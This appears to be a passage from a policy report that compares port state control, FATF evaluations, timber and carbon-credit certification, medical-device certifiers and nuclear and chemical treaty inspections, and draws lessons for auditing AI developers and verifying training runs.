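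The Paris MoU's detention rate rose from 2.99 percent in 2019 to 4.18 percent in 2025, and its analysts found no single type of defect that explains it. Ships may be getting worse, or officers may be getting better at choosing which ones to inspect. The flag lists hardly changed over the same period, so they would have given little warning of a general decline in ship quality.

Port state control also misses ships that stay away from ports. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at their ports, and of "false flags", where a ship claims a registration it does not have. At the IMO meeting in July 2026, Poland raised the same concern about the "shadow fleet" in the Baltic Sea. Auditing states doesn't catch falsely flagged ships either, because they have no real flag state to hold responsible.

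### Choosing a flag, and paying a surveyor

A shipowner can often choose which government regulates the ship. Open registries accept foreign-owned ships and earn fees from each one. Critics call these registries "flags of convenience" because an owner who finds one regulator too strict can move the ship to another. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but lets each state set its own conditions for registration.

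Competition for ships could therefore push standards down, and the worst flags in the table suggest some registries compete this way. But the Marshall Islands is also an open registry, and its detention rate is below the average for all flags. Frequent detentions cost owners money, so a registry can attract customers by keeping its ships off the high-risk list. Port state control makes a lenient flag less valuable, at least to owners who trade with Europe.

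An open registry does not need to employ many inspectors, because flag states commonly authorise classification societies to survey ships and issue official certificates on the state's behalf. These societies are private organisations that set technical standards for ships, and the IMO calls those authorised in this way "recognized organizations". The shipowner usually pays the fee, as is common in private certification. The IMO's auditors check how a state chooses and supervises the societies, but they do not certify the societies themselves.

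Port officers can test the classification societies' work directly. When a ship has a defect serious enough for detention, the Paris MoU decides whether the society that certified the ship shares responsibility, and it ranks the societies by the results. In 2018 it linked 97 of 566 detentions, or 17 percent, to the societies, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*. From 2023 to 2025 the Norwegian-based DNV, one of the largest societies, shared responsibility for detentions in 26 of 18,350 inspections. The smallest societies, which the Paris MoU groups as "other", did so in 35 of 342. A flag state with a small ministry may therefore have safe ships if it hires one of the better societies, even though an audit of the ministry alone might give it a poor score.

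### How the FATF evaluates a country

The FATF's standards cover money laundering (disguising where the proceeds of crime came from) and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. The FATF had 39 members in 2022, and regional partner bodies apply the same standards to most other countries. Government experts from other countries evaluate each country (Rietbroek, 2022). They typically include lawyers, financial supervisors and police or prosecutors.

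In the first part of an evaluation, assessors compare a country's statutes, regulations and procedures, which the country submits, with the FATF's 40 Recommendations, such as those requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology* (2022) lists the ratings for each Recommendation as non-compliant, partially compliant, largely compliant and compliant.

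The assessors then visit the country to find out whether the system works. They interview officials, banks and other businesses, and study cases and statistics. They grade the country low, moderate, substantial or high on each of 11 "immediate outcomes", which are results that a good system should produce. Three of these are that authorities investigate money laundering and punish offenders, that criminals cannot hide behind companies, and that criminals lose their profits.

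Assessors grade a country's results by judgment rather than by formula, because they have to consider its risks. Twenty convictions may be a good result in a small country with little financial crime and a poor one in a large financial centre. Grades for results are therefore more informative than a count of laws, but also more open to argument. The assessed country can dispute a draft, and the final report goes before a meeting of member governments, which will also be assessed in turn. Peer assessors know how a ministry or a prosecutor's office works from the inside, but they may also have reasons to be lenient.

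The two sets of grades have diverged widely. The share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations under the 40 Recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent by 2022, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022). Yet many countries still had trouble prosecuting large cross-border cases and stopping criminals from using anonymous shell companies.

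The gap between rules and results is clearest for shell companies. The FATF (2022) reported that about half of the countries assessed had adequate rules on finding out who really owns a company, but only about one in ten achieved good results. Nearly all countries scored low or moderate on how well banks and other firms prevent laundering. The 34 jurisdictions in the FATF's European partner body were only moderately effective on average in 2021, according to eucrim's *Moneyval*. They were best at assessing risks, cooperating with other countries and using financial intelligence, and particularly weak at supervising the financial sector.

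The difference arises because passing laws is easier than enforcing them. A parliament can pass a model law within months, with help from foreign lawyers, and the legal grade will rise as soon as assessors have read it. Complex prosecutions take years and require trained investigators, independent courts and a government willing to see powerful people charged. ICAO's figures show the same tendency, but the FATF grades results separately, so a country can't make up for weak enforcement with more legislation.

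### The grey and black lists

Bad grades can put a country on one of two public lists. In the last round of evaluations, the FATF considered a country for listing if, for example, it scored low on six or more of the 11 outcomes or failed on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations. The country then usually had a year to improve. If it did not make enough progress, the FATF agreed an action plan with its government and put it on the grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring".

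The black list, for the most serious cases, contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar in late 2025. The FATF asks its members to make their banks take extra care when dealing with black-listed countries and, for the worst of them, to apply countermeasures such as limits on financial dealings. It makes no such request for grey-listed countries. Much of the effect of grey-listing comes from banks and investors, who may decide that business with the country is no longer worth the trouble.

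South Africa's time on the grey list shows that the FATF can demand much more than legislation. After a few months' work, the country's parliament changed several laws in December 2022 in the hope of avoiding the list, but the FATF added South Africa two months later. Some of the 22 items in its action plan required results, such as a sustained increase in investigations of serious and complex money laundering. South Africa needed more than two years to show that it was using the new laws, and it left the list in October 2025.

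Estimates of the economic damage from grey-listing vary widely. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. They used machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for. This helps account for the likelihood that countries with weak institutions would lose investment anyway, but it cannot control for influences that nobody measured.

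Payment records suggest a smaller effect. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), Collin, Cook and Soramäki used data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. After a country was added to the list, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by 7 to 10 percent, and the number it sent did not change. An earlier study, Kudrle's *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (2009), found no consistent effect on banking in the countries it covered. The studies examine different lists, periods and kinds of money, so they do not contradict each other outright. But a government that fears losing 7.6 percent of GDP may be relying on the highest estimate.

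The fear does seem to change laws. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were quicker than others to make financing terrorism a crime. She attributes this largely to the market, since banks move business away from listed countries and their customers then press governments to act. This is plausible and fits the aviation cases, in which governments acted to protect their airlines' access to foreign markets. However, this study again measures only whether countries adopted a law.

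### Whether there is less crime

Critics say that states have learned to pass the laws, set up the agencies and prepare carefully for the assessors' visit without much changing what criminals do. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the whole system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and costs businesses over a hundred times what the authorities recover. Both figures depend on very rough guesses about how much criminal money exists. They also leave out crimes deterred because laundering the proceeds had become too difficult, a benefit that could be large or almost zero. Pol's estimate is good evidence that governments recover little money but weaker evidence that the system achieves little.

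Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested compliance more directly in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up companies, they emailed thousands of firms that sell this service in more than 180 countries. International rules required the firms to identify their customers. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries. The last finding is a problem for any audit based on laws and institutions, because rich countries had helped to write the rules and had long pressed the havens to adopt them.

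The experiment resembles port state control in that outsiders tested the regulated firms without relying on what a government reported. The testers also didn't need an invitation. An international AI body could similarly send prompts to publicly available models to see whether the models still give the help with weapons that their developers say they have blocked. Such a test would be inexpensive, but it wouldn't cover models that developers use only internally.

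The FATF accepts part of the criticism. Its president said in 2022 that no country had a perfect framework, according to Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* (2022). The FATF's handout on the evaluations says that using laws to "deliver results" matters more than having them. In 2013 it introduced grades for results, which in effect responded to the charge that it only counted laws. A three-year review then aimed to make the next round of evaluations "more timely, risk-based and results-oriented", according to the FATF's *Annual Report 2021-2022*.

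That round began in 2024. The FATF plans to evaluate each country about every six years, whereas the previous round took about a decade. A country has three years to carry out the most important recommendations in its report. Assessors grade banks separately from non-financial businesses such as estate agents and lawyers, so that good banking supervision can no longer hide lax supervision elsewhere. The FATF has changed its listing rules to concentrate on its own members and on countries that are rich or have large financial sectors. The poorest countries will usually avoid review unless they pose a significant risk.

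These changes should produce fairer and more current grades, but the 11 outcomes will still mostly measure what authorities do, such as investigating, convicting and confiscating, because nobody can count undetected laundering. A rise in convictions may mean that the police have improved or that there are more criminals to catch. Ship detentions are ambiguous in the same way, although port officers can check some safety conditions directly, such as whether a fire door closes.

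### What an AI audit could take from each

An equivalent of port state control would let the country where a model is sold test it, whatever its home state had certified. The EU already has something like this power under Article 92 of the AI Act. If models from one home state kept failing, that would be evidence against its regulator that didn't depend on the regulator's own paperwork. But the Paris MoU ranks a flag state only after at least 30 inspections in three years, and it has over 14,000 ships a year to choose from. A home state with two frontier developers may not release 30 frontier models in three years. Foreign tests could still catch a dangerous model, but they would seldom produce enough results to grade its home state by formula.

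The FATF's approach can work with fewer cases because its assessors use judgement. For the testing rule, they could ask how many models reached users without proper tests, whether the regulator ever delayed a release, and what happened to developers that ignored bad results. A regulator that had never stopped a release might be supervising very careful companies or might be afraid of them. To find out, the assessors would have to look at some of the models' test results themselves, so the audit of the state would include a check on projects.

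## How outside bodies certify firms and projects

Private certifiers assess individual companies and products, about which audits of states reveal little. They visit the sawmill, factory or wind farm and may never deal with the host country's government. In most schemes, a standard setter writes the rules, certification bodies audit firms against them, and an accreditation body can suspend certifiers that do poor work. The audited firm usually pays for its own audit.

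### Certifying timber

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a non-profit founded in 1993, sets standards for managing forests and handling the wood from them. Most of its certification bodies are private companies. Assurance Services International accredits them, and an accreditation can exclude particular countries. DNV, which also surveys ships, may certify companies anywhere except Russia, Belarus and Myanmar, according to DNV's *FSC® Chain Of Custody certification*.

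A forest-management certificate is a form of project certification because it covers a particular forest. Auditors go there to see how the owner fells trees, treats workers and protects wildlife. Companies that buy, process or sell the wood get a chain-of-custody certificate, which is a form of firm certification. The scheme needs both because a plank from a certified forest looks the same as one from an illegally cleared forest, so only labels and records can distinguish them once they are in the same warehouse.

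FSC's *Chain of Custody Certification* (2026), a draft revised standard, covers the sourcing, processing, trading and distribution of forest products that carry an FSC claim. Under the matching draft, FSC's *Specific requirements for certification bodies* (2026), auditors read records, inspect sites and interview staff.

One important check is to compare how much certified material a company buys with how much it sells. Suppose a sawmill buys 1,000 cubic metres of certified logs and 1,000 of other logs, and half of each log becomes planks. The mill can make at most 500 cubic metres of certified planks. If its invoices show that it sold 700 as certified, the auditor can tell from the records alone that at least 200 came from uncertified wood. This check matters even more when companies mix certified wood with other wood, which Intengine's *Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) Chain of Custody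 Certification* notes they may do under controlled procedures.

Each auditor sees only one company's books, which weakens this check. A trader could buy 100 cubic metres of certified planks, alter the invoice to read 300, and sell 300 as certified. The trader's purchases and sales would agree, and nobody would notice without seeing the supplier's copy of the invoice. Under the 2026 draft's rules for companies with many sites, a company's own central office checks the sites as well as the outside auditor. It evaluates them, sometimes remotely, and records any failures.

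### One wind farm, from design document to credits

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rewarded individual projects that cut greenhouse gas emissions in developing countries. A UN board issued one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a project avoided, and companies in industrialised countries could use the credits instead of cutting their own emissions. A false credit therefore allowed a company to emit a tonne that no project had offset.

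A 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in the Indian state of Gujarat, received CDM support in this way. UNFCCC's *CDM Project Cycle* sets out seven steps, which for an Indian wind farm work as follows:

1. The developer writes a design document, which describes the wind farm, estimates the emissions it will avoid and argues that it needs the credits.
2. India's Ministry of Environment and Forests approves the project.
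3. A private auditor, accredited by the UN board, validates the design document. The auditor normally reads it, visits the site, interviews the people involved, allows 30 days for public comments, settles open questions and writes a report.
4. The CDM Executive Board decides whether to register the project.
5. Once the turbines are running, the developer measures how much electricity they supply.
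6. An accredited auditor verifies the measurements.
7. The board issues the credits.

The argument in the first step is about "additionality", meaning that the project would cut emissions below what would have happened without the scheme. For renewable energy, the board's test compares the project's expected rate of return with a benchmark that investors would accept:

Return without credits < benchmark < return with credits

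For example, if investors want an 11 percent return, a wind farm that would earn 9 percent without credits and 12 percent with them passes. One that would earn 13 percent without credits fails, because somebody would build it anyway.

The number of credits is easier to work out:

Credits per year = electricity supplied × average emissions of the grid's power stations

If the turbines at Jangi ran at 25 percent of capacity on average and the grid's power stations emitted 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the wind farm would supply about 201,000 megawatt-hours a year and earn about 181,000 credits. An auditor can check the electricity meter, but nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the credits. Any estimate of that depends on cost forecasts supplied by the developer.

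A good comparison is the wind farm that another developer finished the same year, 2011, ten miles away at Surajbari without CDM support. It was much smaller, at 7.5 megawatts, had slightly less wind, and was three miles farther from the nearest electrical substation. If this weaker project was worth building without credits, the first one very likely was too.

### How many credits were real

In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) examined 1,346 Indian wind farms, of which 476 had registered with the CDM. They counted a registered wind farm as one that would have gone ahead anyway if another developer had built, without credits, a smaller, less windy and more remote one in the same state and year. They found 257 such farms, which accounted for 52 percent of the credits approved for Indian wind power. This is a minimum, because some profitable wind farms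 had no worse one to be compared with.

The method could mislead if the unsupported developers had some hidden advantage, such as cheaper loans. But the researchers calculated that a hidden factor would overturn the result only if it correlated almost perfectly with both the need for credits and the CDM's decisions. They also estimated that a lottery would have given fewer credits to these projects than the CDM did. In their account, the Indian authorities favoured large projects in good locations and the UN board lacked the resources and political freedom to reject what governments sent it, so they don't put most of the blame on the auditors.

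Their extrapolation to the whole programme, 6.1 billion tonnes of false credits, is much less certain, because other kinds of project may have needed the money more. In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) judged that wind and hydropower projects were unlikely to be additional but that projects capturing methane from landfills and coal mines probably were. Overall, they judged that 85 percent of projects had a low likelihood of delivering real and correctly counted cuts, and only 2 percent had a high likelihood. These figures are expert judgements based on the CDM's rules and how projects had applied them.

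*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions* (2024) looked at carbon credits both within and beyond the CDM and estimated that less than 16 percent of those it examined represented real emission cuts. It found no statistically significant reduction from wind power, but put the figure at 68 percent for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms when factories make certain refrigerants. However, Calel and colleagues recount that some Chinese and Russian factories ran overtime to produce more of the gas, because the credits for destroying it were worth more than the refrigerant. An auditor could correctly confirm that such a factory had destroyed the gas, even though the factory had produced some of it only to earn credits.

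Something similar happened in Chinese manufacturing, where a certified project could make a firm cleaner per unit of output while its total emissions grew. Companies with CDM projects had forecast that their emissions would fall by 20 percent, but emissions rose by 49 percent over four years, according to VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025). *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets* (Chen, Ryan and Xu, 2025), by the same researchers, attributes 35 points of the rise to fast-growing firms being more likely to take part, and the other 14 to the projects themselves, which made production more efficient and so encouraged firms to expand. The split depends on the paper's economic model. Either way, nobody had to account for the growth, because the CDM certified the new equipment and not the company's total emissions.

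### Supervising the carbon auditors

The CDM board also accredited the auditors, and it suspended three of the largest within about fifteen months. It suspended DNV first, in late 2008, after a spot check found five breaches of procedure, according to Reuters' *UN Suspends Clean Energy Project Auditor*. Energy Risk's *UN suspends carbon credit verifier DNV* reported that DNV had validated close to half of all registered projects.

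The board then suspended SGS, which had verified almost half of the scheme's emission cuts (Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009)), in September 2009. It had noticed that documents SGS submitted about one project contradicted each other. Inspectors then visited SGS's British office and found six faults, listed in CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-conformities and Identified Corrective Actions*, including errors in draft reports that internal reviewers had missed and too little evidence that some staff were qualified. The board did not think the contradictions had affected the number of credits already issued, and it ended the suspension less than three months later (IISD 2009).

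The case against the German company TÜV SÜD, in March 2010, was more serious. TÜV SÜD had validated 1,147 projects, nearly a fifth of the total, according to Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors*. The CDM Executive Board found that the company had approved some projects despite its own doubts about additionality. In *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension*, the board concluded that this cast doubt on the company's ability to give an opinion free from "undue pressure". TÜV SÜD could continue most work under existing contracts but could not submit new projects for registration or request new credits. It had six months to correct the faults or lose its accreditation.

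The board was willing to act against important companies, but most of the faults it found at DNV and SGS concerned procedures, files and staffing, which an inspector can check in an office. It was harder, and more important, to check whether the auditors had judged additionality correctly. Carbon Market Watch's *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension* (July 2010) reported a rating of the main auditors against the board's expectations, in which the best received a D and the worst an F. The board had often refused to register projects automatically because it disagreed with the auditors about additionality.

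Governments agreed in November 2025 to close the CDM. The last date for requesting credits was 30 June 2026, according to IETA (2025), and the board is due to stop its main operations, including spot checks on auditors, at the end of 2026. Governments have agreed to let some of the credits, an estimated 3 billion tonnes' worth, into the successor scheme under the Paris Agreement.

### When the audited firm pays

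A company that chooses its auditor can choose a different one next time, so a strict auditor risks losing work to a lenient one even if nobody offers a bribe. Price competition makes this worse when clients want a certificate and don't care how carefully the auditor checks, because the auditor who does the least work can offer the lowest price.

Leniency also carries risks for an auditor, because buyers may stop trusting its certificates and an accreditation body may strike it off. Classification societies in shipping face both risks, and some have very good records even though shipowners pay them. But concern for reputation protects the public only if people eventually find out about bad audits, which is unlikely when, as with additionality, nobody can observe the truth.

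Governments sometimes avoid the problem by doing the checking themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems for high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, or the auditors needed sensitive information. For example, they are heavily involved in approving aircraft but leave most checks on radio devices to private auditors. The comparison didn't measure how well public or private auditors did the job.

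### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily had been required to submit a yearly audit. They hired and paid private auditors, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

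Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

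- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, chosen at random. These "back-checks" typically came ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

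To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

Gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the gaps for water and for air separately, then took the mean of the two averages. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly would score zero. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

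Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The results below are approximate shares of all pollution readings:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

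The auditors' errors in the old system favoured the plants, so carelessness alone does not explain them. For dust and other airborne particles, 73 percent of their readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of back-checks. A reading slightly under the limit makes a plant appear compliant without being suspiciously low.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the new system.

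The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations.

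The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

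The researchers changed everything together, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because a plant could still bribe its auditor under random assignment alone, and a lenient auditor could still win repeat business under back-checks alone.

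There are other reasons for caution. About 30 percent of plants in each system submitted no audit in a typical year, and two years may be too short to find out whether the colleges would eventually start colluding with auditors. Still, the researchers tentatively estimate that, per plant, the reform cost $1,300, including spending on reducing pollution, and produced $7,300 in benefits.

### The PIP breast implants

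A certifier can also fail by checking too little. Under EU law, a company must hire a "notified body", a certifier approved by a member state, before selling breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV SÜD, and then filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they were withdrawn in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

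TÜV Rheinland argues in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the implants. It adds that PIP systematically hid the evidence, and that a court convicted PIP and its managers of defrauding TÜV Rheinland. The certifier had examined the firm's process and nobody had independently tested the implants, but the women who relied on the certificate probably thought somebody had checked what was inside them. An AI certificate could mislead people in the same way if it covered a developer's testing procedures and they took it to cover a particular model.

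A French commercial court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay about $3,300 to each of some 1,700 women. An appeals court cleared it in July 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages (Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015)).

In a German case in February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all necessary steps to investigate. The court left questions of compensation to national law (Taylor Wessing, 2017).

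France's highest court applied this principle in October 2018 and ordered a retrial. TÜV Rheinland's French affiliate had said it checked PIP's raw-material records. The judges reasoned that further investigation might have revealed that PIP bought far too little approved silicone for the implants it sold, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019). An FSC auditor compares logs with planks in much the same way. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent but rejected many claims, including all those from women who received their implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland.

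Mezher (2017) reported in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the scandal heavily influenced the EU's new rules on medical devices. Under the regulation adopted in 2017, notified bodies must make a surprise visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and test samples. For the riskiest devices, including breast implants, they must also check, where appropriate, that purchases of materials match the number of finished products. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now help national authorities assess the certifiers. The manufacturer still chooses its notified body and pays the fees.

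### Who demands the certificate

Certifiers can inspect a forest, a wind farm or a factory directly, but how much they find depends on who pays them, who checks their work, and whether the people who ask for the certificate would lose anything if it were wrong.

In forestry, demand for certificates comes from buyers, including public bodies and builders seeking a green rating. A logging company that doesn't sell to such customers can do without a certificate, so the scheme can miss the worst-managed forests. Demand was stronger under the CDM because companies could use its credits to meet legal limits on their emissions. But a credit counted towards the limit whether or not a tonne of emissions had really been cut. Sellers wanted more credits and buyers wanted cheap ones, so almost no one except the UN board had a reason to reject credits for cuts that hadn't happened.

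Patients with breast implants cared whether the certificate was right, but they had no say in choosing the certifier and could not examine the silicone. In Gujarat the law required the audits, but the regulator had come to consider them so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Better audits gave the regulator information it could use, and the dirtiest plants had reason to fear that it would act on it. An honest audit was unlikely to bring a serious penalty for a plant only slightly over the limit.

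## How treaty inspectors check facilities inside states

Treaty inspectors can enter a nuclear plant because the state has agreed to admit them, even if the plant's owner objects. Private certifiers, such as forestry auditors, are admitted because the owner wants a certificate. Both examine individual sites, but treaty inspectors use their findings to judge whether the state is keeping its promises. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the worldwide ban on chemical weapons, both work this way.

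### From a nuclear declaration to a conclusion

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to IAEA checks, called safeguards. IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for these checks. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use on a state's territory or under its control elsewhere. Their only purpose is to verify that nobody diverts this material to nuclear explosives, so a badly run reactor can pass if all its fuel is accounted for.

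The state must first set up its own system for measuring and recording nuclear material. IAEA guidance also expects it to have a competent safeguards authority. Each plant is divided into "material balance areas", in which the operator records what enters, what leaves and what remains at each stocktaking. The state reports these figures to the IAEA along with information about the plant's design. Inspectors then visit to examine the records and take measurements of their own. The main calculation is simple:

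Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 55. It should have 85 left. If inspectors measure 84.4, 0.6 kilograms is unaccounted for. That may just be measurement error, so the IAEA must state the limits of accuracy along with the amount. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Measurement errors grow with the quantity a plant handles, so the agency also relies on seals and cameras.

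The IAEA uses all this to draw a yearly conclusion about the state. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities, according to IAEA (2025). ICAO conducts about twelve audits a year.

The template also allows the IAEA to ask only for the minimum information it needs, and bars it from sharing what it learns with other states or companies. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on the state's premises without taking copies. The state can also reject individual inspectors, but the IAEA's Board of Governors may act if repeated refusals impede inspections.

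### What Iraq had not declared

Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, and inspectors regularly checked what it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre they had been visiting. Iraq's accounts of its nuclear material could balance because they left out the secret material. The IAEA later acknowledged that its system had focused mainly on what states declared.

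In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model for an additional agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must tell the IAEA about other nuclear activities as well as its stocks of nuclear material, including uranium mining, related research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with a day's notice, and can take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

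The Protocol is voluntary, and it affects how much the IAEA can conclude. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements that year and 137 of them also had the Protocol. The IAEA concluded that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only for the material they had declared. The IAEA says it drew no conclusion for 15 states that still had an old exemption for countries with very little nuclear material. Twenty-seven years after the Board approved the Protocol, the IAEA could give its strongest assurance for about two-fifths of the states with comprehensive agreements.

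An international register of AI training runs would start with the same weakness. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had described its declared runs accurately, but not that it had declared every run.

### When the state refuses

Inspectors cannot force their way into a facility. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran had still not let the IAEA return to them by 19 November 2026 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Inspectors had also not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026).

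The EU noted that the IAEA could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several of these facilities. Under the safeguards template, if the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, its Board can report the state to the UN Security Council without proving that the state built or planned a weapon. A state that refuses inspections therefore risks serious consequences, but how serious they are depends on how other governments respond.

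### Private chemical plants

The chemical industry resembles the AI industry more than the nuclear industry does, because private companies run most of it and compete using secret formulas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds states. Each state must write the treaty's prohibitions into its criminal law, so a company's duties come from its own government.

Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company that makes more than a set amount must report it to the "national authority", an office every member state must designate. The authority passes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which chooses plants to inspect and gives the state at least 48 hours' notice for this class of chemical. For plants that handle certain common industrial chemicals,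 such as phosgene, the state gets five days' notice.

Government officials meet the OPCW inspectors and escort them to the plant. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this at commercial sites. The inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration and check that nobody is making banned agents. A visit to a thiodiglycol plant can last up to four days. The OPCW pays its inspectors, so they don't depend on the company for their next job, whereas private certifiers often do.

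A full chemical analysis could reveal a company's recipe. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore allows "managed access", under which the host may limit what inspectors see as long as they can still answer the question that prompted the inspection. The host can restrict the analysis of a sample to whether it contains listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so inspectors can check for mustard gas without learning how the company makes its dye. The host may also cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers, or limit inspectors to some buildings, which they choose at random. If it withholds something relevant, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way.

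These rules helped persuade the American chemical industry to support the convention, but they may not win over every industry. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

Routine chemical inspections share the weakness that Iraq exposed. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons for destruction, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. A member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. For decades after 1997 no government used this power, probably in part because a search that found nothing would embarrass the government that requested it.

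### What AI inspectors would examine

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the checks in eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include inspectors at data centres, and seven include a register of where AI chips are. Six would track chips as factories make them. Fewer include a way to check a training run after it has finished. Four would ask for cryptographic proof of how the developer trained the model, and three would rerun part of the declared work to see whether it produces the same result.

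Data centre records can also be used to check a developer's figures:

Training operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

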